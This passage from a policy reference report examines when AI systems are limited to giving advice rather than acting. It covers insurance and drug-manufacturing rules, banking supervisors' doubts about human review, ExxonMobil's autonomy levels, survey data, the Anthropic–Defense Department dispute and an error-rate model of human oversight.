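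The prohibition does not mention approvals. Another sentence in the statute reserves "a determination of medical necessity" for professionals. Read alone, that sentence could cover approvals, but the usual reading is that software may approve a request by itself. Other states have followed with their own versions. A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, while Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually.

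These laws limit software according to whether it could wrongly approve or wrongly refuse a request. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for a scan. The software would approve 800 and refuse 200, and 2% of the decisions in each group would be wrong. It would therefore approve 16 unnecessary scans, which would cost the insurer $16,000 at $1,000 each. If a doctor's review costs $40, reviewing all 800 approvals would cost $32,000, twice what the insurer would save if the doctor caught every error.

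Reviewing the 200 refusals costs $8,000 and could help four patients who needed the scan, one of whom might have a tumour. The error rate is the same in both groups, but human review is worth far more for the refusals. Insurers also save money by refusing care, so without a law they have less reason to correct wrongful refusals.

The argument is weaker where treatment itself is dangerous. An unnecessary spinal operation may injure the patient as well as waste money, so approving one automatically calls for more caution than approving a scan. For some decisions, an error in either direction can cause harm. Heparin is dangerous at too high or too low a rate, so a hospital could not simply let the software raise the rate and leave reductions to a doctor.

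Requiring a human to make the decision to refuse a claim also does little if the review is nominal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was meant to speed up payment. California's requirement to consider the patient's circumstances prohibits such a brief review, but a regulator would need records of how reviewers worked to enforce it.

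### Generative AI in drug manufacture

Drug makers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules for making medicines consistently and safely. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) reports that the EU and an international association of medicines inspectorates published Annex 22, a draft annex on AI, on 7 July 2025 and invited comments until 7 October.

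The draft covers only machine-learning models that do not change during use (static) and always give the same output for the same input (deterministic). *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) quotes the draft as saying that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Critical applications are those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In less critical work, companies may use generative AI if qualified staff take responsibility for confirming that its output is suitable.

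In critical work, the exclusion is stricter than an advisory-only cap, because a manufacturer could not use a language model even to recommend whether to release a batch of medicine, with a person making the decision. The draft is much more permissive towards older kinds of AI. A static model that spots cracked vials could reject them automatically if the company had tested it well enough.

If a company has reduced its testing of a model the draft covers because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any manual process. A person may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company has tested the model. Drapeau summarises this as an inverse relationship, in which weaker evidence about the model requires stronger evidence about the people who check it.

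Industry objected to the exclusion. Drapeau, who writes from experience in drug manufacture, argues that factories already manage the variability of human workers through training, procedures and named responsibility, without expecting them to be deterministic. The comparison has some merit, but an inspector's mistakes are usually confined to her own shift, while a flaw in a shared model can affect every factory that uses it.

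Drapeau also identifies several reasons why the draft's controls would be hard to apply to language models:

- A company cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
- A model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it produced that answer.
- A model can give a false statement a high probability, so its confidence score may not warn anyone.
- A supplier can change a hosted model without the manufacturer's knowledge.

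These are reasons for the exclusion at least as much as against it. Drapeau proposes testing the person and the software together. A reviewer would qualify to use one version of a system for one task, and would have to requalify if the system, version or task changed. The company would test whether she could spot an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. This would measure her catch rate, the share of the system's errors that she notices and corrects.

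He acknowledges that this is difficult, since the reviewer sees a finished document and the model can sound as certain when it is wrong as when it is right. The draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but according to Drapeau, most companies have never measured the error rate of their human process.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' working group wrote the draft, is reconsidering the exclusion. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page describes a workshop with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed session for the drafting group on 1 July. EMA asked experts how well technical safeguards could prevent or contain fabricated data and wrong recommendations, and how much human oversight companies would still need. It also asked whether AI should stay excluded from some critical decisions whatever the safeguards.

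Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that EMA may relax its position, though he says this is his own inference. On 11 August 2026, the July 2025 draft was still the published text. The working group planned to give the European Commission a final version in the last quarter of 2026.

### Banking supervisors and the limits of human review

Financial supervisors have begun to doubt that a person can review everything an AI agent does. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of financial regulators, considered overall accountability more important.

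On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that regulators had designed the existing frameworks without autonomous agents in mind, and that firms probably could not have a person check "all agent actions". She suggested that regulators might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. In questions afterwards, she added that a human must take responsibility for the model, according to the Chinese news report *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘* (Wallstreetcn).

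A rough calculation supports Breeden. If a bank's agents made 200,000 payments a day and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the bank would need more than 200 reviewers working eight-hour days, and 30 seconds would rarely be enough to discover a fraud. The bank could still carefully review a few hundred large or unusual payments, which her remark about "all agent actions" does not rule out.

Review by individual firms would also miss some of the danger to markets. Breeden warned that agents responding in similar ways to the same event could amplify price swings. A person approving one firm's sale might find it sensible without knowing that agents at 50 other firms were selling too. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide limits or kill switches, which would work even if every individual trade looked reasonable.

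These concerns are partly about the future. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that shopping agents had so far mainly made recommendations, while people completed the purchases. Technology and payment companies were already trying to automate the purchases too. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

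Firms had raised similar doubts in February at roundtables with the Bank of England (2026), where participants said that AI agents challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several added that validation based on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs would not be sustainable. Members of an advisory group of industry and academic experts also expected human involvement to become harder to maintain, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

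The FSB published its proposals on 10 June as a menu of 12 sound practices that financial institutions could apply, so they impose no cap (FSB, 2026). Seers reports that the FSB considered AI agents a distinct challenge to human oversight. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the advice on oversight as a response to the limits of human review at scale. Software can check far more transactions than people can, but a monitoring model might share the blind spots of the model it monitors.

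Banks want to keep this flexibility. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) urged the FSB in July to retain a proportionate, principles-based approach and not to turn its examples into detailed requirements. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI can create risks.

Making a senior manager answerable for an agent's losses gives her a reason to pay for testing, limits and monitoring, but it does not stop a particular bad payment, as human review can. If regulators punish managers only after large failures, a bank may still take too much risk for years, especially if other firms or customers would bear most of the loss.

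### How the sectors set the limit

The rules differ most in what a developer gains by producing better evidence.

| Rule | What sets the limit | What better evidence can change |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | The data, the user and whether the user can review the advice | It may support a claim to the exemption, but acting alone requires device review |
| FDA authorisation of eye screening | Evidence for a defined task | The system may decide without a clinician |
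| California's SB 1120 | Whether the decision approves or refuses care | Nothing; a professional must still make refusals |
| Draft Annex 22, generative AI in critical work | The type of technology | Nothing, unless EMA changes the draft |
| Draft Annex 22, static deterministic models | Testing and the importance of the process | The company may need less human review |
| FSB proposals for banks | The firm's own judgement | Whatever the firm decides |

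Inspectors can easily apply a limit based on technology, because they can check whether a factory uses a language model without judging how good the model is. But the limit applies equally to poor and excellent models, and it can become outdated quickly. EMA was reconsidering its exclusion within a year of publishing it.

Evidence-based limits are more responsive, and the eye-screening case shows that a regulator can apply one to a system that still makes mistakes. They are also expensive, so a small developer may limit its system to advice because it cannot afford a trial, even if the system would have passed. The evidence covers only the task and setting tested, so a company would need new evidence before extending the system to another disease. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing instead gather evidence during use, under supervision that loosens in stages.

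Where regulators leave the choice to firms, a bank can match its controls to the size and reversibility of each payment more precisely than a general rule could. The FDA exemption also gives developers a choice, but it makes advice the cheaper option for many products. A firm may therefore limit its software to advice more because of approval costs or fear of liability than because it has found that human involvement makes the outcome safer.

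## Company reports and surveys on why systems are capped

Companies rarely publish their reasons for limiting a particular system to advice, but ExxonMobil has. Zheng and colleagues, all ExxonMobil employees, describe two systems the company uses and explain why one may only advise while the other may act under supervision.

### Two systems at ExxonMobil

The advisory system helps engineers who run "unconventional" oil and gas fields, such as shale fields. The engineers have to review about 20,000 field reports a year, including free-text job logs, inspection records and equipment drawings. When an engineer asks a question, a coordinating program passes it to a specialist sub-agent. One sub-agent searches the operational databases, another reads operating procedures and old case files, and a third interprets drawings and charts of pump performance. Others look for signs of equipment failure,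 watch sensor readings and calculate the right size of tubing for a well. Each sub-agent reasons in short chains of steps, and rule-based tools check its work.

The other system fills gaps in the sensor readings that drilling rigs send to a central platform. When asked, it locates the gaps, reads the job logs to work out the cause, and starts a "backfill" job to restore the missing data. It may start these jobs itself, but a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions, and can intervene or reverse them.

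### How the reviewers assigned the levels

ExxonMobil's procedure begins with a capability grade from C1 to C5. A C1 system recognises patterns when someone calls it, and a C2 system can help a person decide. A C3 system can complete a task a person has defined, a C4 system can plan and finish open-ended work from a goal, and a C5 system can run an entire operation. The grade limits the level of permission a system can be given, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3, which allows it to act under supervision.

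The company grades each system as a whole. Each sub-agent in the data-repair system would be C3 on its own, but the system is C4 because together they pursue a compound goal. The oil-field assistant is C3 because its coordinator follows a set workflow and sends each question to one specialist.

Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with help from questionnaires and trained risk advisers that the company already had for earlier kinds of AI. The data-repair system could have operated at up to A4, where nobody would have watched the individual steps. The company chose A3 because an unsupervised backfill job could corrupt other data pipelines, introduce unnoticed errors or waste computing power. The oil-field assistant could have operated at A3, but the company limited it to advice (A2).

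| | Oil-field assistant | Data-repair system |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | C3 | C4 |
| Permission | A2, advice | A3, supervised action |
| Can staff verify the output? | Not against independent ground truth | Yes, against ground truth |
| Can staff undo a mistake? | Largely not, once equipment is in the well | Yes, according to Zheng and colleagues |
| Does the work need expert judgement? | Frequently, including unwritten knowledge | Not given as a reason |
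| Who is accountable? | The engineer who decides | A human supervisor; the system also carries the user's identity through to each tool |

Both systems ended up one level below their maximum, but Zheng and colleagues say this is not always necessary. They expect most real applications to operate between A1 and A3.

The procedure contains no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. Organisations following it are also supposed to give a system no more autonomy than they are prepared to be accountable for, so the result partly depends on how cautious the managers are. Two companies could follow the same steps with the same software and reach different answers. Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how much such judgements vary to future work.

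### Does the argument support the cap?

Zheng and colleagues argue that when the oil-field assistant fails, it produces "a flawed recommendation that a human reviewer can catch". But one of their reasons for limiting it to advice is that nobody can verify its outputs against an independent source of truth. It is unclear how the engineer would recognise a flawed recommendation without that source.

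Organisations limit systems to advice partly because people can often reject a recommendation without knowing the correct one. An engineer may see that a recommended pump is too wide for the well, or that the software has used a report from a neighbouring well. She is much less likely to notice that a plausible pump is 15% too small.

Work on testing industrial advice supports this. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to judge a language model's proposed action separately from its diagnosis of the fault. The proposal must include the model's evidence, the checks the model has made, the limits of its authority and how staff could recover if the action went wrong. An evaluator program then applies pass-or-fail checks, including a prediction of the physical consequences. A recommendation that fails any of these checks is ineligible, however good it is otherwise.

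A model can correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend something that breaks a procedure or relies on a suspect sensor. It can also diagnose a problem incompletely and still sensibly recommend waiting or calling for help. Misra and colleagues have built the checks for two types of plant, a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and stress that passing them does not show a system is safe to deploy.

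Checks like these can detect some bad advice even when the correct answer is unknown, but software can perform many of them. ExxonMobil's assistant already has rule-based checks. The engineer's distinctive contribution is therefore likely to be knowledge the software lacks, such as her memory of how a particular well behaved after its last repair. That is a good reason to involve her in the decision, but it doesn't mean she will catch most errors.

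Engineers also have limited time. 20,000 reports a year is 80 per working day, and the assistant would save engineers little time if they reread every report behind every answer. Suppose it misread 2% of the reports, or 400 a year. If the engineers caught 70% of those mistakes, they would still miss 120. Zheng and colleagues report neither an error rate nor a catch rate, and catch rates have varied widely in experiments on people working with AI advice.

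More seriously, the argument compares the cap with the wrong alternative. Zheng and colleagues contrast a flawed recommendation with an "unsanctioned action", but their definition of A3 includes action that a person has approved. If the assistant drafted an order for new tubing and sent it only after an engineer approved it, the engineer would have the same chance to spot a bad choice as she has now.

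A wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once a crew has installed it in a well, but the company could cancel the order weeks earlier. That risk justifies a careful human decision before installation, but doesn't by itself justify preventing the software from preparing or filing the order.

As in the heparin example, plain advice still gives the engineer another chance to notice a mistake, and the software cannot send the wrong order. These advantages seem modest, and their value depends on how engineers behave when they approve an order.

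The case for giving the data-repair system more authority also has a weakness. Zheng and colleagues call its repairs reversible, but the harms they list include "silent data-quality regressions". Staff can reverse a bad repair only after somebody notices it, and by then an engineer may have used the corrupted readings to make a decision about a well. Zheng and colleagues accept that the company could reasonably have limited this system to advice as well, so the procedure does not give a single right answer.

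The paper reports no results for either system, so an outside reader cannot tell how often the assistant was wrong, how often engineers rejected its advice, or whether supervised repairs caused fewer problems than manual ones. It is good evidence of how one large company reasons about autonomy, but it doesn't show that the cap has prevented an accident.

### What surveys show about practice

Surveys suggest that formal limits on autonomy are common, though their questions rarely match the definition of an advisory-only cap. In a survey of US business leaders published in September 2026, the accounting firm KPMG found that 49% of organisations "have defined high-risk scenarios where autonomous AI decision-making is prohibited".

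A company would count towards the 49% if it had banned autonomous decisions in one scenario and allowed them in all others. The wording also covers only *autonomous* decisions, so a bank could truthfully say that it prohibits them for payments even if its software makes each payment once an employee approves it.

Companies are setting these limits while they expand their use of agents. KPMG reports that the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 53% to 62% in one quarter, and the share of leaders confident they can manage AI risk at scale rose from 57% to 73%. Prohibiting autonomy in a few dangerous areas may make managers more willing to allow it elsewhere.

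The previous quarter's survey, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), asked 204 leaders of US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion how they planned to reduce the risks of agents over the next 6 to 12 months. The most common answer, given by 52%, was to have a person validate outputs without overseeing each action or decision. KPMG calls this "human-in-the-loop", but it is looser than requiring approval for every action and much looser than an advisory-only cap.

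A year earlier, companies sounded more cautious. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) for the third quarter, 61% said they were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight, up from 45% in the previous quarter. The share that chose to validate outputs without overseeing each action rose from 25% to 42%. Respondents could evidently choose both. Validation was the most popular choice in 2026, so if KPMG offered the answer about discomfort again, no more than 52% can have picked it. That would be a decline from 61%, although the samples may have differed.

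Leaders also described what makes their organisations override an AI system. In the 2026 survey, 47% named a conflict with legal or regulatory requirements and 43% named low confidence or quality scores. Only 29% named a difference between the AI's recommendation and business judgement, and 33% said overrides happened case by case without formal criteria. Among 100 technology leaders in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026), the share who named a difference from business judgement was also 29%.

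These answers matter for the ExxonMobil argument, which depends on an expert noticing that a recommendation looks wrong. Many large companies seem to rely more on signals such as a legal conflict or a low confidence score. These signals are useful, but they do little to catch a mistaken recommendation that is lawful and has a high confidence score.

Companies may also lack people who can review the systems' work. KPMG found that 67% of technology leaders considered human oversight skills, such as knowing when to escalate a problem, one of the biggest challenges in deploying agents, compared with 43% in the general survey. Technology companies deploy agents more widely, so they may have discovered the problem earlier.

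Other surveys find that controls are falling behind. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI could act on its own. EY (2026), an advisory firm, found that controls at the companies it surveyed were not keeping pace with the deployment of autonomous systems. But controls can also cause delays. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), 75% of 1,667 executives said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action.

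KPMG and EY sell advice on AI governance, and IBM sells AI software. A finding that companies need better governance benefits a firm that sells it, though that does not make the numbers wrong. The respondents are senior managers, who may know their organisation's policy better than what happens in practice. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,131 leaders and found that 86% of organisations with established returns from AI had a formal layer of AI management spanning several functions or the whole enterprise, compared with 31% of those still experimenting. Good management might produce the returns, or companies might build the management layer after AI has produced them.

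*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments through interviews. It found that 68% of production agents carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Builders named reliability as their main difficulty. This supports the view that companies limit autonomy partly because they don't trust the software to work unaided for long, not just because of law or habit. But an agent that takes ten steps by itself is already doing much more than advising.

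Usage records show a similar pattern. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through its developer interface, and that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions, and "involved in some way" could mean anything from carefully approving an action to starting the task and leaving.

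### Professional norms and the wish for someone to answer

Some professions would expect a person to decide even if the software were excellent. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers prohibits engineers from signing plans they did not prepare or direct. An engineer who signs a drawing vouches for it and may lose her licence if the work is negligent. ExxonMobil's wish to keep accountability "squarely with the human decision-maker" fits this tradition.

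Lawyers have a similar rule. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers remain responsible for work they produce with AI, and that how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The year before, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT.

In medicine, patients' preferences reinforce the doctors' norms. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked roughly 11,000 American adults how they would feel if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Sixty per cent said they would be uncomfortable, but only 33% thought this would make patients' health outcomes worse. Many people therefore seem to object for reasons other than health outcomes. The survey is old, and most respondents had probably never used a modern chatbot.

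*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports experiments in which participants were less willing to use a medical service when a machine provided it, because they worried that it would overlook what was unusual about them. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. Keeping patients willing to use its software could therefore be a sensible commercial and human reason for a hospital to limit the software to advice. However, the participants were reacting to descriptions, and the experiments did not measure whether the doctor's involvement made anyone safer.

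Accountability is plausibly a safety measure when extra effort helps a professional check advice, since the risk of losing her licence gives her a strong reason to make that effort. If she can't tell good advice from bad, the threat of punishment may only make her anxious, or lead her to choose whichever option is easiest to defend.

There is some evidence that doctors have an incentive to act defensively. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge imaginary malpractice cases as if they were jurors. A doctor who accepted AI advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than one who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. A doctor who knew this would have a reason to follow conventional advice even when she suspected the patient needed something else.

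### What workers want to hand over

Workers vary in how much control they want over AI systems. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. The workers welcomed automation for 46% of the tasks, often because it would free their time for more valuable work. When they rated how much human involvement they wanted on a five-point scale, an equal partnership with the AI was the most common choice in 47 of the occupations. They often wanted more involvement than AI experts considered technically necessary. Lack of trust in the software was their most common worry, ahead of losing their jobs.

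An equal partnership lets an AI system do much more on its own than an advisory-only cap does. These workers would probably accept much more automated action if they could choose which tasks were automated. An employer who limits a whole product to advice may therefore be leaving them with tasks they would happily give up.

KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that executives saw resistance to agents among 20% of employees, up from 5% a quarter earlier. To explain the resistance, 53% of executives cited trust and ethical concerns, 55% job security, and 51% additional workload or complexity, up from 28%. Human checks are meant to reduce this resistance, but they could increase it because reviewing AI output is extra work.

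Stated preferences like these can explain why an organisation sets a cap, but they are weak evidence about safety. A worker may distrust software because she has seen it fail or because she fears it will replace her, and she would give the same survey answer in either case. To tell these reasons apart, an employer would need to compare the tasks workers want to control with the tasks where their control reduces errors.

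### The reviewer as the one who takes the blame

Wanting someone to answer for the outcome can also be seen as a way to shift blame onto that person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in automated systems the human operator takes the damage instead, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

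Elish's 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*, discusses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. On Flight 447, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish pointed out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

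In both of Elish's cases, people supervise machines that act. Under an advisory-only cap, the person makes the decision and has more opportunity to refuse. If an engineer ignores an obvious warning in the software's output, it seems fair to hold her responsible.

The criticism is convincing when the engineer has responsibility without the means to exercise it. She is likely to fail if she has two minutes for each recommendation, no access to the underlying reports and a manager who questions every rejection. The criticism may apply to ExxonMobil, which makes the engineer accountable for outputs that the company says nobody can independently verify. Zheng and colleagues do not say how much time engineers have or what happens when they approve bad advice, so it is unclear whether the criticism is justified there.

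Executives say that responsibility lies above the person who reviews the AI's output. In KPMG's 2026 survey, 32% said that the chief executive or executive committee was accountable for business decisions that AI informs or executes, 34% named another senior executive, and 14% named the head of a business unit. But an executive may be accountable to the board while the reviewer loses her job. A company could reduce this risk by recording how much time and information the reviewer had, and by examining how far the software contributed to the error before disciplining anyone.

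### When the customer wants fewer limits than the developer

In most of these cases, the organisation using the software decides how far to restrict it. In early 2026, however, the US Department of Defense demanded fewer restrictions than its supplier would accept.

Anthropic won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military used Claude on classified networks. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He later gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

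Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused the day before the deadline. He supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he objected that current AI models were not reliable enough and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. Anthropic was therefore defending a form of graduated autonomy for weapons.

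The department said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful military operations the department could carry out. Officials feared that a supplier might refuse a request, or argue over the meaning of its terms, during an emergency. They also pointed out that the law and the department's own policies already applied. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every attack, so "any lawful use" could include a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the department's internal review.

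On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for firms it linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It accepted all lawful uses but said its models would not direct autonomous weapons. As part of its safeguards, OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself.

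Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government had also made the designation under a separate procurement law. Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined on 8 April to suspend it while considering the case. Both rulings were provisional and concerned the government's treatment of Anthropic, not whether AI was reliable enough to control weapons.

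Each side had a reasonable point about who should set the limit. Unlike Anthropic, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights. If a military depends on a supplier's approval, a change in the company's management could also disrupt its plans. But the developer knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and the civilians a faulty weapon might kill have no say in the contract. The department said it did not want such weapons, which somewhat weakens its case against the clause, though it could consistently refuse on principle to let a supplier write the rule.

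Amodei's argument about reliability is the one that evidence could settle. A developer could measure how often a model misidentifies targets under realistic time pressure, with and without a person checking them. Neither side published such a comparison during the dispute.

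## Theory: when a human decision makes the outcome safer

Neither Anthropic nor the Defense Department compared a machine working alone with one whose output a person checks. The result of such a comparison depends mainly on three numbers. The model below, an illustration made for this reference, shows how they combine.

### A model of errors

Let *a* be the system's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. Let *w* be the rate of wrongful override, the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer replaces with wrong decisions.

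If the machine acts alone, the error rate is *a*. Under an advisory-only cap, it is

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

The first part counts the machine's errors that get past the reviewer, and the second counts the good advice that she spoils. The cap reduces errors only if she rescues more cases than she spoils, so *ac* has to be larger than (1 − *a*)*w*. Solving for *a* gives

*a* > *w* / (*c* + *w*)

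Suppose a doctor catches 60% of the heparin software's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct recommendations. The threshold is then about 3.2%. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong, she corrects 30 of the 50 errors but wrongly overrides 19 of the 950 correct recommendations. The 20 errors she misses and the 19 she introduces add up to 39, so the cap cuts the error rate from 5% to 3.9%.

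Now suppose the developer improves the software until only 2% of its recommendations are wrong. The doctor misses 8 of the 20 errors and wrongly overrides about 20 of the 980 correct recommendations. The cap raises the error rate from 2% to about 2.8%, although she is working as well as before.

| Catch rate | Wrongful override | The cap reduces errors if the machine's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
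| 90% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 2% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *c* to *w*, which measures how well the reviewer can tell bad advice from good. In the last row she can't tell them apart and rejects one recommendation in five at random, so she would reduce errors only if the machine were wrong more than half the time.

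Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A doctor who notices 75% of the errors and finds the right dose in 80% of those cases has a catch rate of 60%. Training her to notice more errors would achieve little if she could not work out the right dose.

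Adding a second reviewer does not always help. Suppose two doctors check each recommendation independently and either can reject it. Together they catch 84% of the errors, but they also wrongly reject about 4% of the correct recommendations. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, the final error rate is 4.6%, higher than with one doctor. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the second doctor reduces the final error rate from 5.8% to 5.2%.

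Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, add that further review can help when the first reviewer missed a failure they could have recognised, but not when reviewers lack the understanding to recognise it. In that case, the second doctor would overrule more good advice without catching any more errors.

The model treats *c* and *w* as fixed, but both may change as the software improves. A doctor who rarely sees an error may check less carefully, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. If her catch rate fell to 40%, the threshold would rise to 4.8%. But greater trust might also halve her rate of wrongful overrides to 1%, which would lower the threshold to 2.4%. Experiments on people deciding with AI advice have measured both rates.

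The formula also applies to acting with approval, since a person makes the decision there. Carrying out the decision by hand is safer only if it changes the rates in the formula. Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time. Entering the order herself raises the share of these errors the doctor catches from 60% to 65%, but she mistypes 0.5% of orders. The final error rate would be 4.1%, compared with 3.9% if she had clicked to approve.

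### Severity, delay and unread advice

Some errors do much more harm than others. If a machine error does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful override, the cap reduces total harm when *a* exceeds *w*/(*kc* + *w*). With the doctor's original rates and *k* = 10, the threshold falls from 3.2% to about 0.33%.

The cap therefore helps even when the software is wrong only 2% of the time. If a wrongful override causes one unit of harm and an uncorrected machine error causes ten, the software's 20 errors in 1,000 cases cause 200 units of harm without the cap. Under the cap, people miss 8 of those errors and wrongly override the software about 20 times, which makes more errors in total but causes only about 100 units of harm.

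This weighting suits decisions in which the machine might do something drastic and the person might only fail to act. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1980 incident in which American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but staff compared different warning systems and discovered that the alarm was false. They were able to override it and prevent a potentially catastrophic error because they had evidence that did not come from the faulty system.

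Sometimes wrongly overriding the software is more dangerous than following its bad advice. If the software correctly recommends less heparin and the doctor refuses, the patient may bleed to death. In such cases *k* could be below 1, and the software would have to be worse before limiting it to advice made the outcome safer.

Waiting for a person can also do harm. If the doctor's rates are the original ones, the software is wrong 5% of the time and all errors are equally serious, the cap prevents 11 errors per 1,000 cases. If the delay causes more than 11 equally serious harms in those 1,000 cases, the machine should act alone. Manheim and Homewood point out that some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, work too fast for any person to supervise them in real time. Engineers have to set limits for these systems in advance.

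Advice is also useless if nobody reads it in time. Suppose the doctor never sees 3% of the recommendations, and that doing nothing is harmful when the advice was right and harmless when it was wrong. Missing correct advice then has the same effect as wrongly overriding it, while missing incorrect advice has the same effect as catching the error. The threshold error rate rises from 3.2% to about 7.5%, so the cap would make outcomes worse for software that is wrong 5% of the time.

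### Leaving the minor cases to the machine

Under graduated autonomy, an organisation can let the AI system make minor decisions that staff can easily reverse, and keep a person in charge of the rest.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases are minor and 200 are serious. The machine is wrong 2% of the time in both groups, and the reviewer has the same rates as before. A machine error does one unit of harm in a minor case and ten in a serious one, and a wrongful override always does one.

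| Who decides | Harm in minor cases | Harm in serious cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Person decides everything | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Machine decides minor cases, person decides serious ones | 16 | 20 | 36 |

The split also gives the reviewer five times as long for each case she sees. If the extra time raised her catch rate from 60% to 70%, the total harm would fall to 32.

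The main risk is that the organisation sorts cases wrongly. In this example, the split would do less harm than the cap until about 60 of the 200 serious cases went to the machine by mistake. If a machine error in a serious case did 100 units of harm instead of ten, about five misdirected cases would cancel the benefit. An organisation that delegates minor decisions in a dangerous field may therefore need to test its sorting more carefully than the decisions.

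Being able to reverse an error reduces its harm only when somebody notices it in time. Suppose an error does ten units of harm if it stands and one if staff reverse it. The average harm per error is 1.9 units if staff notice 90% of errors in time, but 5.5 if they notice half.

### What a clean record proves

Before an organisation gives a machine authority, it needs to know that the machine's error rate is low enough. Under the "rule of three", if a system has had no failures in *n* independent cases, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

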